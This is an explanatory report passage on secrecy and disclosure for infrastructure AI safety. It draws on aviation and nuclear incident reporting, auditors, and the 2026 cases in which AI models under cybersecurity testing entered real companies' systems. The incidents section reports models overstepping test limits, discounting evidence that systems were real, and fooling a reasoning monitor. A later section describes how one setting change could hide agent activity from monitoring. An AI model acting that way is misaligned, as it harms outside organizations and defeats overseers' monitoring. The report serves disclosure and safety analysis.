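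Secrecy also has to end at some point, or the operator can postpone the repair indefinitely without harming its reputation. A fixed publication date puts pressure on the operator to make the repair. For infrastructure AI, that date could follow the plant's maintenance schedule, so that staff who can take a controller offline only once a year have at least one shutdown to repair it before publication.

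### One model used by many operators

When many operators use the same model or component, a single compromise can expose all of them, even if they are otherwise unconnected. Thapa and colleagues call this "common-mode" risk. In Swire's terms, the defense has low uniqueness, because an attacker who learns to mislead one copy has probably learned to mislead the rest. Both effects Swire describes grow with the number of users, since a warning helps more defenders and a leak exposes more targets.

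Warning operators privately also gets harder as their number grows. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a leak among three operators means about a 3.5% chance for each. With fifty operators at the same 3.5%, the chance that at least one leaks is about 83%. Swire likewise argued that if thousands or even millions of people have to know about a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to fix it, hackers will soon know too, and elaborate efforts to prevent leaks will be expensive and achieve little. So a weakness shared by fifty utilities can probably stay private for weeks, which may be enough for a quick repair, but is unlikely to stay private for years.

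Swire suggested variety as one defense. If a software company shipped many slightly different versions of a program, an attack that worked on one might fail on another. Utilities that retrain a controller on data from their own rivers incidentally get a little of this variety. But one utility's test results are then less applicable to other utilities' controllers, so publishing them helps other operators less.

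### What AI vulnerability discovery does to secrecy

Hiding a weakness works only while attackers can't find it for themselves. In 2026 software flaws became much easier to find. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws without special tools, by reading code as a human researcher would and studying past fixes. In the spring Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a restricted program that uses a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software. Within a month the program had found more than 10,000 candidate flaws that the model rated high or critical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Checks had confirmed 1,094 of them as that serious, and only 97 had a patch.

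By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. At least for this kind of software, repairing flaws is now slower than finding them.

Attackers don't need Anthropic's restricted model to find and exploit software flaws. The security company Forescout tested 50 models, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that in 2026 all of them completed basic vulnerability research tasks and half produced working exploits without human help. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at the research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new flaws using Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run without the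 developer monitoring its use.

In the worked example, suppose that attackers' AI tools are likely to find the fault anyway, so that the yearly chance of an attack is 4% if the utility says nothing and 5% if it publishes. Publication then adds only one percentage point of risk, which costs $500,000, while the other operators still gain $600,000. Publishing is now $100,000 better than silence, whereas before it was $1.4 million worse. Telling only the three operators is $550,000 better than silence. Repairing the fault matters much more than the choice about disclosure, because it would bring the chance of an attack from 4% back to 1% and save the utility $1.5 million a year.

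But AI also helps unskilled attackers turn a published description into a working attack, which enlarges the group that Shevlane and Dafoe thought would benefit most from publication. Publishing an unrepaired flaw is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, while hiding one gives protection for less time. Forescout concludes that organizations can no longer assume a flaw can wait months for coordinated disclosure, because several people may find it at once. The company sells security products and benefits when customers see flaws as urgent, but its own test results support the conclusion. IT Brief New Zealand makes a similar argument about the market for secret flaws, whose value depends on few people knowing about them.

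It is less clear how far this extends to infrastructure AI. The Anthropic figures are for open-source code, which a model can read in full. A supplier's private code is harder to search, though an attacker who gets a copy of the product can still test it. An assessment also contains facts that aren't in any code, such as how long staff need to take over by hand or which backup meter is out of service. Better methods of finding flaws in code do little to reveal these facts unless the attacker is already inside the network, so withholding them is still worthwhile.

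Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws reported under the project had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold descriptions of unrepaired flaws, but that reason doesn't cover everything an outsider might need to check the company's totals.

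### Can harmless details add up to a plan?

People who favor secrecy can reasonably object to sorting facts into dangerous and safe, because an attacker can combine many harmless details. RAND did not study what someone could create by combining data from different sources, but it warned that separate pieces might be more useful to an attacker together. About 40% of the datasets that it rated as having some significance were tools that let a user compare or analyze sites. Combining information used to take skill and patience, but AI systems now do much of it.

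For example, one utility that publishes the name and version of its AI controller tells an attacker very little. But if fifty utilities that use the same controller do so, then once someone finds a flaw in one version, attackers can see which plants are vulnerable. Each utility could still apply RAND's tests to its own document and find nothing wrong with it.

The argument has no natural limit, because any fact might be a piece of something. It would even justify the Army base's decision to take street names off its maps. A better test is whether a detail gives an attacker something they could not get from the rest. RAND similarly said that anyone who wants to restrict information should show how an attacker would use it. In the example of the fifty utilities, the scarce piece is the link between a plant's name and its version number. Keeping that link private until the plants have installed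 an update would prevent an attacker from compiling the list, and every utility could still publish its test results and near misses.

No single utility would notice the problem, because each sees only its own document. A utility deciding alone would probably conclude that publishing its version number does no harm, but that stops being true if the other forty-nine do the same. The supplier knows all its customers, and a regulator could ask for the list. Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than what one more publication would add, and a regulator setting rules for assessments can ask the same question.

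## When does secrecy stop operators learning from failures?

Organizations often fail to read or act on the warnings they receive, although the worked example assumed that operators would do both. There is fairly good evidence, though thinner than supporters suggest, that staff report more of their mistakes when the reports are confidential. It is much harder to establish that these reports prevent accidents, and people who defend confidential reporting tend to treat the two claims as one. Warnings had been coming in for a long time before the worst US air accident in more than 20 years.

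### How a pilot reports a mistake

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly cleared a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. In December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA started a reporting program the following May, and NASA took it over in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA had realized people would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them.

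Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews can file a report, which takes about half an hour. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they can send an alert, with identifying details removed, to whoever can fix it. They group reports about the same event and pick some for fuller analysis, sometimes phoning the reporter to clarify a point. They then send back the strip with the reporter's name and address, destroy the original report and put the anonymous version in a database that anyone can search.

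The returned strip proves that the person filed a report. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent and they filed within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone with another violation in the past five years.

NASA publishes reported mistakes but keeps confidential who made them. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, it says the program has never revealed a reporter's identity. When it receives FOIA requests, it relies on the exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy to protect reporters' identities. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) label, by contrast, protects the contents of a submission as well as the submitter's name.

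The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of just over two million. NASA told AVweb, in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, that the 2023 surge was a good sign. It may be, but more flights or more hazards would also produce more reports. Most reports also now come through airlines rather than directly from pilots. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting programs. The other 18,900 would come directly to NASA, which is still about four times the original rate.

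Nobody has removed the confidentiality protections to see what happens, so we can only infer whether they cause the reporting. NASA predicts a significant loss of safety data without them, and 640 members of the public sent comments that overwhelmingly supported the programs, but these are the opinions of people who like the system. The FAA expected people not to use a program it had only just created, and its opinion carries more weight because it gave up control of the program as a result.

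NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. Some led to specific fixes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather and to move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that its published chart and its controllers' chart showed a holding pattern turning in different directions. A discrepancy like that can kill people, so it is reasonable to think that alerts have prevented some accidents, but nobody can count how many. Airline crashes became much rarer over the life of the program, but engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved, so it is unclear how much the alerts contributed.

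NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. At least at one time, it also lacked the money to study most of the reports it received. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that analysts fully processed only about 20% of them and that funding had been flat since 1997.

### What the authorities knew before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The helicopter was flying a charted route, Route 4. Even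 a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude over the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching the runway the airliner was using.

The public learned in March 2025 that airplanes and helicopters had often come close to each other at the airport. FLYING reported more than 15,000 near misses from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. "Near miss" is too strong for most of the 15,000, because the rules let a helicopter pilot who could see a jet take responsibility for avoiding it, and crews did this routinely. But the FAA had the data behind the figure before the crash. The table draws on *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), in which the NTSB's chairwoman gave a Senate committee the final report's full analysis, and on *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026),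 a presentation by the agency's safety data specialist. PSA is the regional carrier that flew the jet.

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Who could use it before the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports; the FAA's air traffic arm had limited access |
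| Collision warnings in cockpits | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | PSA reviewed warnings on its own jets, often months later; the FAA's air traffic arm had limited access |
| ARIA, the FAA's automatic risk detector | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA reviewers; PSA had no access |
| PDARS, an FAA archive of radar data | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA, which did not use it to track close encounters; PSA had no access |
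| The Army's own reporting systems | None | The Army, which did not ask for FAA data or routinely use what the FAA published |

Most of the data belonged to the FAA, so secrecy cannot explain why it did nothing. According to Homendy, the problem was partly how its staff read the data. ARIA generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Because the rules allowed pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight, a dangerous pass could be compliant. The FAA also had no agreed definition of "too close", so reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same event.

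Controllers had also warned the FAA directly. A near collision at about the same spot in 2013 led them to form a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did neither, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior management. The group then asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying hotspots were for movement on the airfield. FAA rules require a yearly review of such charts, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one would speak only after her retirement was final. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations.

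Restricted access did matter for everyone else. Helicopters routinely set off collision warnings in the cockpits of arriving jets, but most of the helicopters' operators didn't know because nobody told them. One company found out and changed its procedures, fixing its part of the problem without any enforcement pressure. This is a single case, but it is the closest the investigation came to a test of what sharing the information would have done. An Army representative testified that the Army would also have found the information valuable.

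Publication would not necessarily have prevented the crash. NASA's public database already contained some reports of close calls near the airport, and the Army ignored data that it could have obtained on request. Readers also cannot interpret a figure of 390 encounters a month without knowing the figures for other airports, so the NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters with a single definition. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close call promptly. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts six weeks after the crash, and it has since used the same kinds of data to look for similar conflicts at other airports.

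The investigation also bears on the first claim, about whether people report. Controllers at the airport's tower had a protected reporting program and filed 520 reports between January 2011 and August 2023. Pilots in the Army brigade also had a reporting system, but they submitted no hazard reports in the year before the crash and gave investigators no reason. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they did not report because of the effort, fear of consequences and a belief that nothing would change. Confidentiality addresses only the fear of consequences. The belief that nothing would change was also the most likely reason so few companies sent documents to the PCII program.

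### The nuclear industry's private grades

Nuclear operators built a far more secretive arrangement after an accident with a history much like that of TWA 514. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached them. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also cut back the water, and part of the core melted.

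That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose reports were at issue in the *Critical Mass* case. Every US company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO circulates reports among its members and sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other plants, spends a couple of weeks there and gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which the public does not see.

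INPO replaced publicity with pressure from the plant owners' peers and their insurer. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company had scored. The executives cared because, after Three Mile Island, they all knew that another company's accident could close their own plants. The mutual insurer that covers the utilities' plants adds financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and taking the grades into account when it sets premiums.

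Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing. INPO privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment that blamed its senior management, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

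The typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and well below once a year by the 2000s. INPO's supporters give it much of the credit for this improvement. Skeptics answer that the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, that utilities bought better simulators and equipment, and that every reactor operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. Secrecy makes INPO's effect even harder to judge, because researchers could not get the grades they needed to test whether low ones predicted later trouble.

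The most serious embarrassment came at Davis-Besse again. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin liner to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. The industry had known for years that such leaks could corrode steel, and warnings had circulated widely, so the plant's operators had received the lesson but did not use it.

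### Why one AI failure concerns every user of the model

Babcock & Wilcox's customers ran similar reactors, so a valve that stuck at a plant in Ohio could also stick at one in Pennsylvania. Copies of an AI model are more alike than reactors are, so an unusual input or an attack that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty utilities use the same chlorine controller, and that each year a rare kind of storm has a 2% chance of misleading the controller at any given plant. A single utility has an 82% chance of going ten years without seeing the problem, and could then honestly report a clean record. If the storms are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the fifty sees it in any single year. If the utilities pool their logs, they will probably discover the fault within a year or two, but if they keep their logs secret, each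 can learn of it only from a storm at its own plant.

Pooling failure reports works less well once utilities have retrained their controllers, so a report helps others only if it gives the model version, the conditions and any local changes. A later update can also bring back a fault that seemed fixed.

No equivalent of ASRS or INPO collects such reports from the operators of infrastructure AI. Sector information centers share warnings about attackers, and the mandatory cyber incident reports that Congress ordered in 2022 will not cover failures that involve no intruder. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage, so it tends to miss failures that companies kept internal. Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), found the channels for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI far less developed than those for software. They proposed a standard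 report form, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a coordinating body that would pass each report to every developer it might affect, since a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

### The 2026 disclosures

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and a government laboratory disclosed that models had entered real organizations' computer systems or taken other unauthorized actions online during cybersecurity tests.

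| Date | Who disclosed | What they published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Models left an isolated test environment and reached systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three incidents, with a timeline, the number of test runs searched and a list of its own mistakes |
| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own testing |
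| August 5 | Meta | A short statement about one incident, and a promise of a full report |
| September 9 | Anthropic | A fourth incident, a revised explanation and the record of one test run |
| September 18 | Google | A short statement that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May |

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's announcement, the company began searching 141,006 test runs and halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models had been told that these had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.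 By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had waited for a victim to complain, it might never have looked.

Anthropic's public disclosure likely led Meta to discover its own breach, but this is unproven. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, 2026). Irregular's spokesperson said this was the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries*, 2026). Meta may have checked its tests because Anthropic had publicly called on other developers to do so. But Anthropic had told Irregular on July 27, so Irregular could have alerted its other customers privately. Either way, a report about one customer's tests evidently helped uncover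 the same fault in another's, as should happen when customers share a supplier. The British case had a different cause, because the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Google was the last to disclose, and did so only after a newspaper had the story. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking it and accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. Google told the affected companies and worked with Irregular to change the tests, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). These were the right private steps and may have been enough for the three companies, but they did not help the other developers that used the same testing firm. If Google or Irregular understood the fault when it happened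 in May, warning Irregular's other customers could have stopped their tests two months before Anthropic stopped its own. By September, Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

The companies' published accounts also differed in how much others could learn from them. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. While collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a group of test runs that its first search had missed, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. In September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation.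 The models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly, and the company said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Google said it did not consider its own incident a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. That may be right, since Gemini stopped once it had worked out that the systems belonged to real companies. But Anthropic made the same kind of judgment in July and reversed it after six weeks of further work, and outsiders cannot test Google's judgment from its short statement.

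The September report includes a finding that would be useful to any operator that relies on one AI system to monitor another. Anthropic ran its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the records of the incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A company that disclosed only that an incident had occurred would not have shared this finding.

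### When confidential reports have led to repairs

The confidential systems that produced learning all sent reports to a body that could not punish those who reported. NASA cannot suspend a pilot's license, and INPO cannot close a plant. These systems also had a regulator nearby with the power to act. The FAA could correct its own charts after an alert, and the NRC could shut Peach Bottom. At Reagan National, the body that received the warnings was also the one that would have had to admit a mistake, and hundreds of reports and a formal proposal achieved nothing.

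The lesson also has to reach people who run the same equipment or share the same airspace, quickly and with enough detail to act on. United did not share its warning outside the company. The helicopter operator changed its procedures because somebody finally told it what its aircraft had been doing. An AI supplier or testing firm likewise has to pass warnings on to all its customers. The law may need to require this, because each warning makes the firm's own product look worse.

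Sending lessons to operators is not enough, as the 2002 hole at Davis-Besse shows. Somebody also has to check what the operators did with them. INPO does this by sending people back to the plant. This is probably the hardest part of INPO's work to copy, because it is expensive and depends on companies believing that they will suffer for one another's accidents. Fifty water utilities that share a supplier, spread across the country and mostly owned by cities, have less reason to believe this.

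Anonymity is also harder to arrange for infrastructure operators. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if three utilities use a controller and only one had a bad storm in March, the other two will know who filed a report that mentions it. INPO kept the public out but never tried to hide its members from one another. A reporting system for infrastructure AI would probably start with few enough users to face the same choice.

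## Who can check an assessment that the public cannot read?

When the public cannot read a safety assessment, it has to rely on those who can. For infrastructure AI in the United States, these are mainly federal auditors, the EPA, consumer advocates in utility price cases, federal judges, and outside evaluators whom a company invites. Their powers differ a great deal.

| Who checks | What they can read | What they can publish | What they can compel |
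| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, the federal auditor | Federal agencies' records, including PCII | Findings, without sensitive details | Access to agencies' records, but no changes |
| EPA, for drinking water | A utility's certificate, and the assessment itself if inspectors ask for it | General findings and enforcement actions | Corrections, through orders and penalties |
| Consumer advocates | Confidential filings in a case before a state commission | Testimony with the confidential passages removed | Documents, with the commission's backing |
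| Judges in FOIA lawsuits | Any withheld record, if they choose to read it | Their reasons | Release of records that are not exempt |
| Invited evaluators | What the company agrees to show | What the contract allows | Nothing |

### Auditors and the federal AI assessments

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The first assessments were due to DHS within 90 days, and the agencies were to repeat them every year. According to GAO's audit of the results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), nine agencies, including EPA and the Department of Energy, wrote 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections.

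The agencies did not publish most of the assessments. The Department of Energy released a summary of its work in April 2024, and DHS drew on all the assessments for the guidelines it issued to operators that month. The guidelines reported that the agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and that most sectors had adopted it for work that was already partly automated, but they included no information about the quality of the assessments.

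GAO's auditors read all 17 assessments. They used federal guidance to pick six activities that a sound risk assessment should include, checked the list with DHS and outside experts, and compared each assessment with it.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Assessments that fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | 0 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely each one is | 0 | 17 |
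| Evaluate the level of risk, combining likelihood and harm | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 17 |

The agencies could list uses of AI and good safety practices, but they mostly failed to connect the two. One assessment described the risks of using AI to configure and run networks and mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable, without naming any. Sixteen of the 17 assessments gave no likelihoods. Anyone deciding what to fix first or what to publish needs those likelihoods. In the worked example of the shared controller fault, publishing was right if it raised the yearly chance of an attack to 1.2% and wrong if it raised it to 5%.

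The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data. David Hinchman, who led the audit, said in GAO's 2024 podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* that the agencies had trouble finding specific cases of an AI technology in use in a specific system, which suggests that they were seeing few of the operators' own assessments. But GAO also found a simpler cause. DHS gave the agencies a template in which it did not ask for likelihoods, the level of risk, or measures matched to risks, and most agencies followed it. DHS was also the main reader of the assessments, so it was badly placed to notice what it had left out. It revised the template in August 2024, during the audit, but still did not fully cover likelihood.

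GAO checked whether the assessments were complete, not whether they were correct. An agency that gave a badly wrong likelihood for every risk would have done better in GAO's table than one that gave none. GAO also declined to say which agency or sector each finding concerned, because the contents might be sensitive. One assessment offered no ways to reduce risk, and the people who depend on that sector can't find out that the assessment covers it. It is hard to see how hiding this improves security, since the gap was in a document rather than at a plant.

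GAO recommended that DHS quickly complete its guidance and share it with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and set a target of March 31, 2025. But GAO cannot order agencies to act, and the program lost its legal basis on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, days before the second round of assessments was due. In March 2025 he ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS told GAO that no sector risk assessments could go ahead until the review of the main policy memorandum ended. As of July 2026 the recommendation was still open and the target had moved to March 31, 2027. There seems to be no public record of a second round. Meanwhile, the FAA deployed its traffic-planning tool and California's grid operator began piloting a language model.

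The public knows about this delay because GAO posts the status of its recommendations, which is an advantage auditors have over the other checkers. Still, sector assessments are probably the easiest kind to publish, since they don't have to name any plant. In January 2025 EPA published an assessment of physical and cyber threats to the water sector, according to GAO's page about an earlier audit. If EPA could safely publish that, it is not obvious why a sector's list of AI uses and risks had to stay private.

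### Utilities that certify their own assessments

GAO mainly audits federal agencies, so it would not normally read a utility's assessment of its own plant. For drinking water, that task falls to EPA under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which requires utilities to certify their risk assessments. The law applies to the roughly 10,000 community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Their assessments are due every five years and must cover natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including the resilience of computers and automated systems.

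An AI dosing controller is an automated system, so the invented city utility would have to include it. The near miss during the storm would fit the water law better than the PCII definition, because the water law covers natural hazards as well as attacks. An ordinary software error on a calm day might fall outside both.

A 2002 law required utilities to send their vulnerability assessments to EPA, which had to protect them. The 2018 law replaced submission with certification and required EPA to destroy the old assessments or return them to utilities that asked. In a sense, this solves the secrecy problem, because an assessment that EPA does not hold cannot leak from EPA or be requested from it under FOIA. It also means EPA could not compare the assessments of, say, fifty utilities that had bought the same controller.

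EPA learned more when its inspectors visited. In an enforcement alert in May 2024, the agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of this part of the law. Some had left sections out of their assessments or emergency plans. Inspectors also found unchanged default passwords, single logins that all the staff shared, and former employees who still had access. EPA said it had taken more than 100 enforcement actions under these provisions since 2020.

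The 70% figure may overstate the problem nationally, because inspectors may have chosen systems they already suspected, and a missing section is less dangerous than a default password. But the inspected utilities had the same duty to certify as other utilities, and certification had not prevented these failures. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of a careful assessment unless someone regularly reads a sample of the documents behind it.

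EPA has struggled to do that more widely. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, a federal appeals court put the policy on hold, and EPA withdrew it that October. GAO reported in August 2024 that earlier requirements and the 2024 policy memorandum directed EPA to identify what powers it needed to make the sector address risks. The memorandum also confirms EPA as the lead agency for water and is among the policies now under review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector*.

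### Consumer advocates who promise to keep quiet

Privately owned utilities usually need a state commission's approval for their prices. They file evidence to get it, and opposing parties can ask for more. When some of the evidence is confidential, the commission can issue a protective order that lets named people read it if they agree not to reveal it or use it outside the case.

In a 2026 dispute, California's consumer advocacy office, Cal Advocates, asked the utility PG&E for the total electricity demand it expected from data center projects, to judge whether the company's application was reasonable and how it would affect bills. PG&E claimed that it did not have to produce confidential information. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission rejected this claim. The commission already had a process for protecting such material, and PG&E should have used it without waiting for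 Cal Advocates to file a motion.

PG&E's reluctance had some basis. In a filing, it argued that its nondisclosure terms were consistent with a rule that restricts what it can reveal about customers' energy use unless the commission orders the disclosure or the customer agrees. But an order from the commission would remove that obstacle, and the advocates were asking for a total.

The same process could work for infrastructure AI. Suppose a private water company wants its customers to pay for an AI controller. An advocate could demand the safety assessment, question the engineers, hire an expert, and file testimony with the sensitive passages blacked out. The commission could then refuse to let the company pass on the cost, or attach conditions. Of the checkers in the first table, advocates are closest to an ordinary member of the public because they share customers' interests, but they also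 have most of an insider's access.

Getting access can take outside groups so long that the case proceeds without them. The California Public Utilities Commission gives groups that do not trade in the energy market access to the big utilities' market-sensitive data as long as they sign a protective order or confidentiality agreement. In a case about wireless service, the consumer group TURN had to negotiate with each company instead. It reported that it had tried many times to reach nondisclosure agreements with three major carriers and had not signed one, while the carriers were marking significant parts of their answers to the judge as confidential. TURN asked the judge to issue a standard order modeled on one from an earlier case. A standard order that applies from the first day prevents a company from gaining an advantage by drawing out negotiations.

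Advocates also argue mostly about money, and few of them employ anyone who can judge a controller's test results. If an advocate found something alarming, the protective order would stop them from telling the people who drink the water, who would see only the redacted testimony and the commission's decision. Most state commissions have little or no authority over city-owned utilities, so this route would probably not be available for the invented city utility.

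### What a judge can find out

In a FOIA lawsuit, the judge can order the agency to produce any records it has improperly withheld. In principle, the requester has the advantage, because the judge decides the matter afresh, without assuming the agency was right, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2*.

The requester has to argue about a document that only the other side has read. Courts reduce this problem with a *Vaughn* index, a list in which the agency describes each withheld record or passage and the exemption that covers it. It is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who sought the government's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff in a 1973 case. For the invented water assessment, an entry might read "Part 5, two pages, weaknesses in alarms and training data, Exemption 4." A resident would learn from this that the utility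 knew of weaknesses, but not whether they were serious.

Judges settle nearly all FOIA cases on written submissions, and they give the agency's submissions great weight. They presume that officials make sworn statements in good faith if the statements are reasonably detailed and nothing in the record contradicts them. A requester who merely disagrees about the danger of release will lose to an agency that has relevant expertise and has explained its reasoning in enough detail. Most courts defer even more when the agency relies on classification or on a secrecy law related to national security. It is unclear whether the 2002 law behind the PCII label counts as such a law.

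The judge can also read the withheld record privately. Congress wrote this power into FOIA in 1974, after the Supreme Court had held that judges could not look inside classified files to check whether they were properly classified. In that case, 33 members of Congress had requested reports on an underground nuclear test in Alaska. Private review is optional, and judges tend to use it when the documents are few or the agency's explanation is vague. It is a good way to catch the kind of labeling that Bayer's lawyers attempted, because a judge can tell a training record from a security plan without engineering knowledge.

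A public-records lawsuit is a poor way to check whether an AI system is safe. The judge decides whether an exemption applies, and a dangerously careless assessment can be as exempt as a good one. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit allowed a federal agency to withhold flood maps for two dams on the Rio Grande, accepting the agency's prediction that attackers could use them to work out which communities a breach would hit. People in those communities had an obvious use for the same maps, but the exemption did not allow the court to weigh that use, and the court had no reason to ask whether the dams were sound.

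Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. This requirement does not apply where another law forbids release, as with Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). If a utility got its assessment labeled as PCII, a judge could therefore no longer ask whether releasing it would cause harm, which is one of the main questions in such cases.

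### Evaluators who are there by invitation

Judges and advocates read documents, but a skilled evaluator can test the system itself and find weaknesses that the assessment's writers missed. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly tested them remotely before release, so they learn how a model behaves but little about how the company controls it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly an employee's access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at a desk in its offices. The paper describes two trials. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring skipped it. METR thought this would have been very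 hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another fault, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

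How much the public learns from such visits depends on the terms of publication. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| What gets published | What a reader learns | Main drawback |
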